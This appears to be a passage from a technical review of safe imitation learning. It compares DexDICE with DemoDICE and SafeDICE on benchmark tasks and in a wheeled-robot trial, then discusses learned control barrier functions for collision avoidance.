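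The two versions of DemoDICE make it harder to say how much the support constraint contributes. Both minimise the objective that matches both sets of frequencies, with β = 0.1, so with perfect estimates they would learn the same policy. But DemoDICE-S, which takes its training steps from the 10 cautious runs, was safe on 32 tasks, while DemoDICE-U, which takes them from the whole unlabelled set, was safe on only 12, so where a method gets its actions evidently matters a great deal. DexDICE also uses the whole unlabelled set, which makes DemoDICE-U the fairer comparison, and against it the support constraint looks very effective. DemoDICE-U's failures are also what one would expect from a small β and estimates that are never quite zero.

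In further tests on six tasks, DexDICE stayed under the limit on average when given six or more cautious runs. It struggled when given two, and also when only 5 per cent of the fast runs were safe, which left little overlap between the two sets of demonstrations.

### The robot trial

Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to drive to a goal past two obstacles. One operator used a joystick to record 114 runs, 10 of them deliberately cautious and 10 deliberately aggressive. Each time step the robot spent within 0.65 metres of an obstacle counted as a violation.

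| | Goals reached | Time to goal | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning only steps that pass the cut-off | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |

Twenty directed demonstrations were enough to produce a policy that was about as fast as the aggressive imitators and kept its distance from the obstacles. The policy cloned from the cautious runs took twice as long and still sometimes came too close to them.

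Ten trips are too few to establish a low failure rate. A policy that failed on a quarter of its trips would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten in a row. The robot test was also not fully offline, because the researchers first checked each candidate policy in a simulator they had calibrated to the robot. They used κ = 0.2 instead of the benchmark's 0.01.

### SafeDICE and the cost of labels

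In an appendix, Seo and colleagues compare DexDICE with SafeDICE on the same 38 tasks. SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 tasks, and DexDICE at its standard κ exceeded it on 7. COptiDICE, which was given the true reward and cost of every step, exceeded it on 19, so SafeDICE did about as well with far less information.

Seo and colleagues attribute SafeDICE's violations to unsafe demonstrations that didn't cover all the unsafe behaviour. The input data may be another cause, because the paper lists only unsafe and fast recordings, without the unlabelled set that Jang and colleagues designed SafeDICE for. SafeDICE may therefore have had to extract its preferred behaviour from the fast recordings, 97 per cent of which broke the limit in one task. Estimating that share as 95 per cent would leave a target that is still 40 per cent unsafe.

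SafeDICE needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which may already be on file but would be dangerous to stage on a real road. DexDICE instead needs two sets of good-faith demonstrations, which a team can ask people to provide. If a safety rule such as a speed limit changes, the team has to record or label only DexDICE's cautious set again.

Gaps in the labels can also lead SafeDICE to copy dangerous manoeuvres, whereas they lead DexDICE to avoid harmless ones. For a car or a surgical robot, avoiding a harmless manoeuvre is usually a much less serious mistake. DexDICE is vulnerable to unsafe steps in recordings labelled cautious. In a test on one task, it tolerated a moderate number of unsafe runs among 200 cautious ones, but it normally receives only 10 cautious runs.

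### Learned barrier functions

A barrier function, an idea from control theory, restricts how a system may move between states instead of listing permitted actions. It gives each state a number h(s), positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. In its simplest form, the rule is that every step must satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − k) h(s), with k between 0 and 1.

With k = 0.1, h can fall by at most a tenth of its current value per step, so a car that starts with a positive h slows as it approaches danger, and h never drops below zero. If h is already negative, the same rule forces the car back towards safety.

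Engineers usually design h by hand, which is difficult when the danger is hard to define. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) give tailgating as an example and learn h from expert demonstrations instead. *Latent Policy Barrier* is more similar to DexDICE because it treats the demonstrations as the boundary between familiar, safe states and unfamiliar, unsafe ones.

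*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method that needs only the positions an expert passed through, without safety labels or recorded actions. It trains the barrier function h to separate the expert's movements from the learner's, treating the expert's as safe and the learner's as unsafe. The learner then practises, guided by h, and the cycle repeats. The labels become less accurate as the learner improves, because more of the movements labelled unsafe are actually safe.

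Practice lets this method encounter situations missing from the demonstrations, which an offline learner cannot do. In the hardware experiment, the experts drove a small car in an empty room, so their recordings contained no obstacles. The learner encountered obstacles in simulation, and h could account for them because its inputs included whether the spot under the car was occupied.

Vishwakarma and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each method on the real car, in four obstacle layouts. The two versions with a barrier function never collided, while the same algorithms without one collided in 10 and 6 trials. But the version that plans its route reached the goal in only 13 trials, and the version with a directly trained policy reached it only once, so its lack of collisions is much less impressive.

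Collisions also kept happening during training, although the barrier function made them less frequent. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the learner would have to crash to learn. Vishwakarma and colleagues add that the method can be too conservative when the expert shows only a few of the valid ways to do a task. Over-conservatism is also the main drawback of restricting a policy to what cautious drivers have demonstrated.
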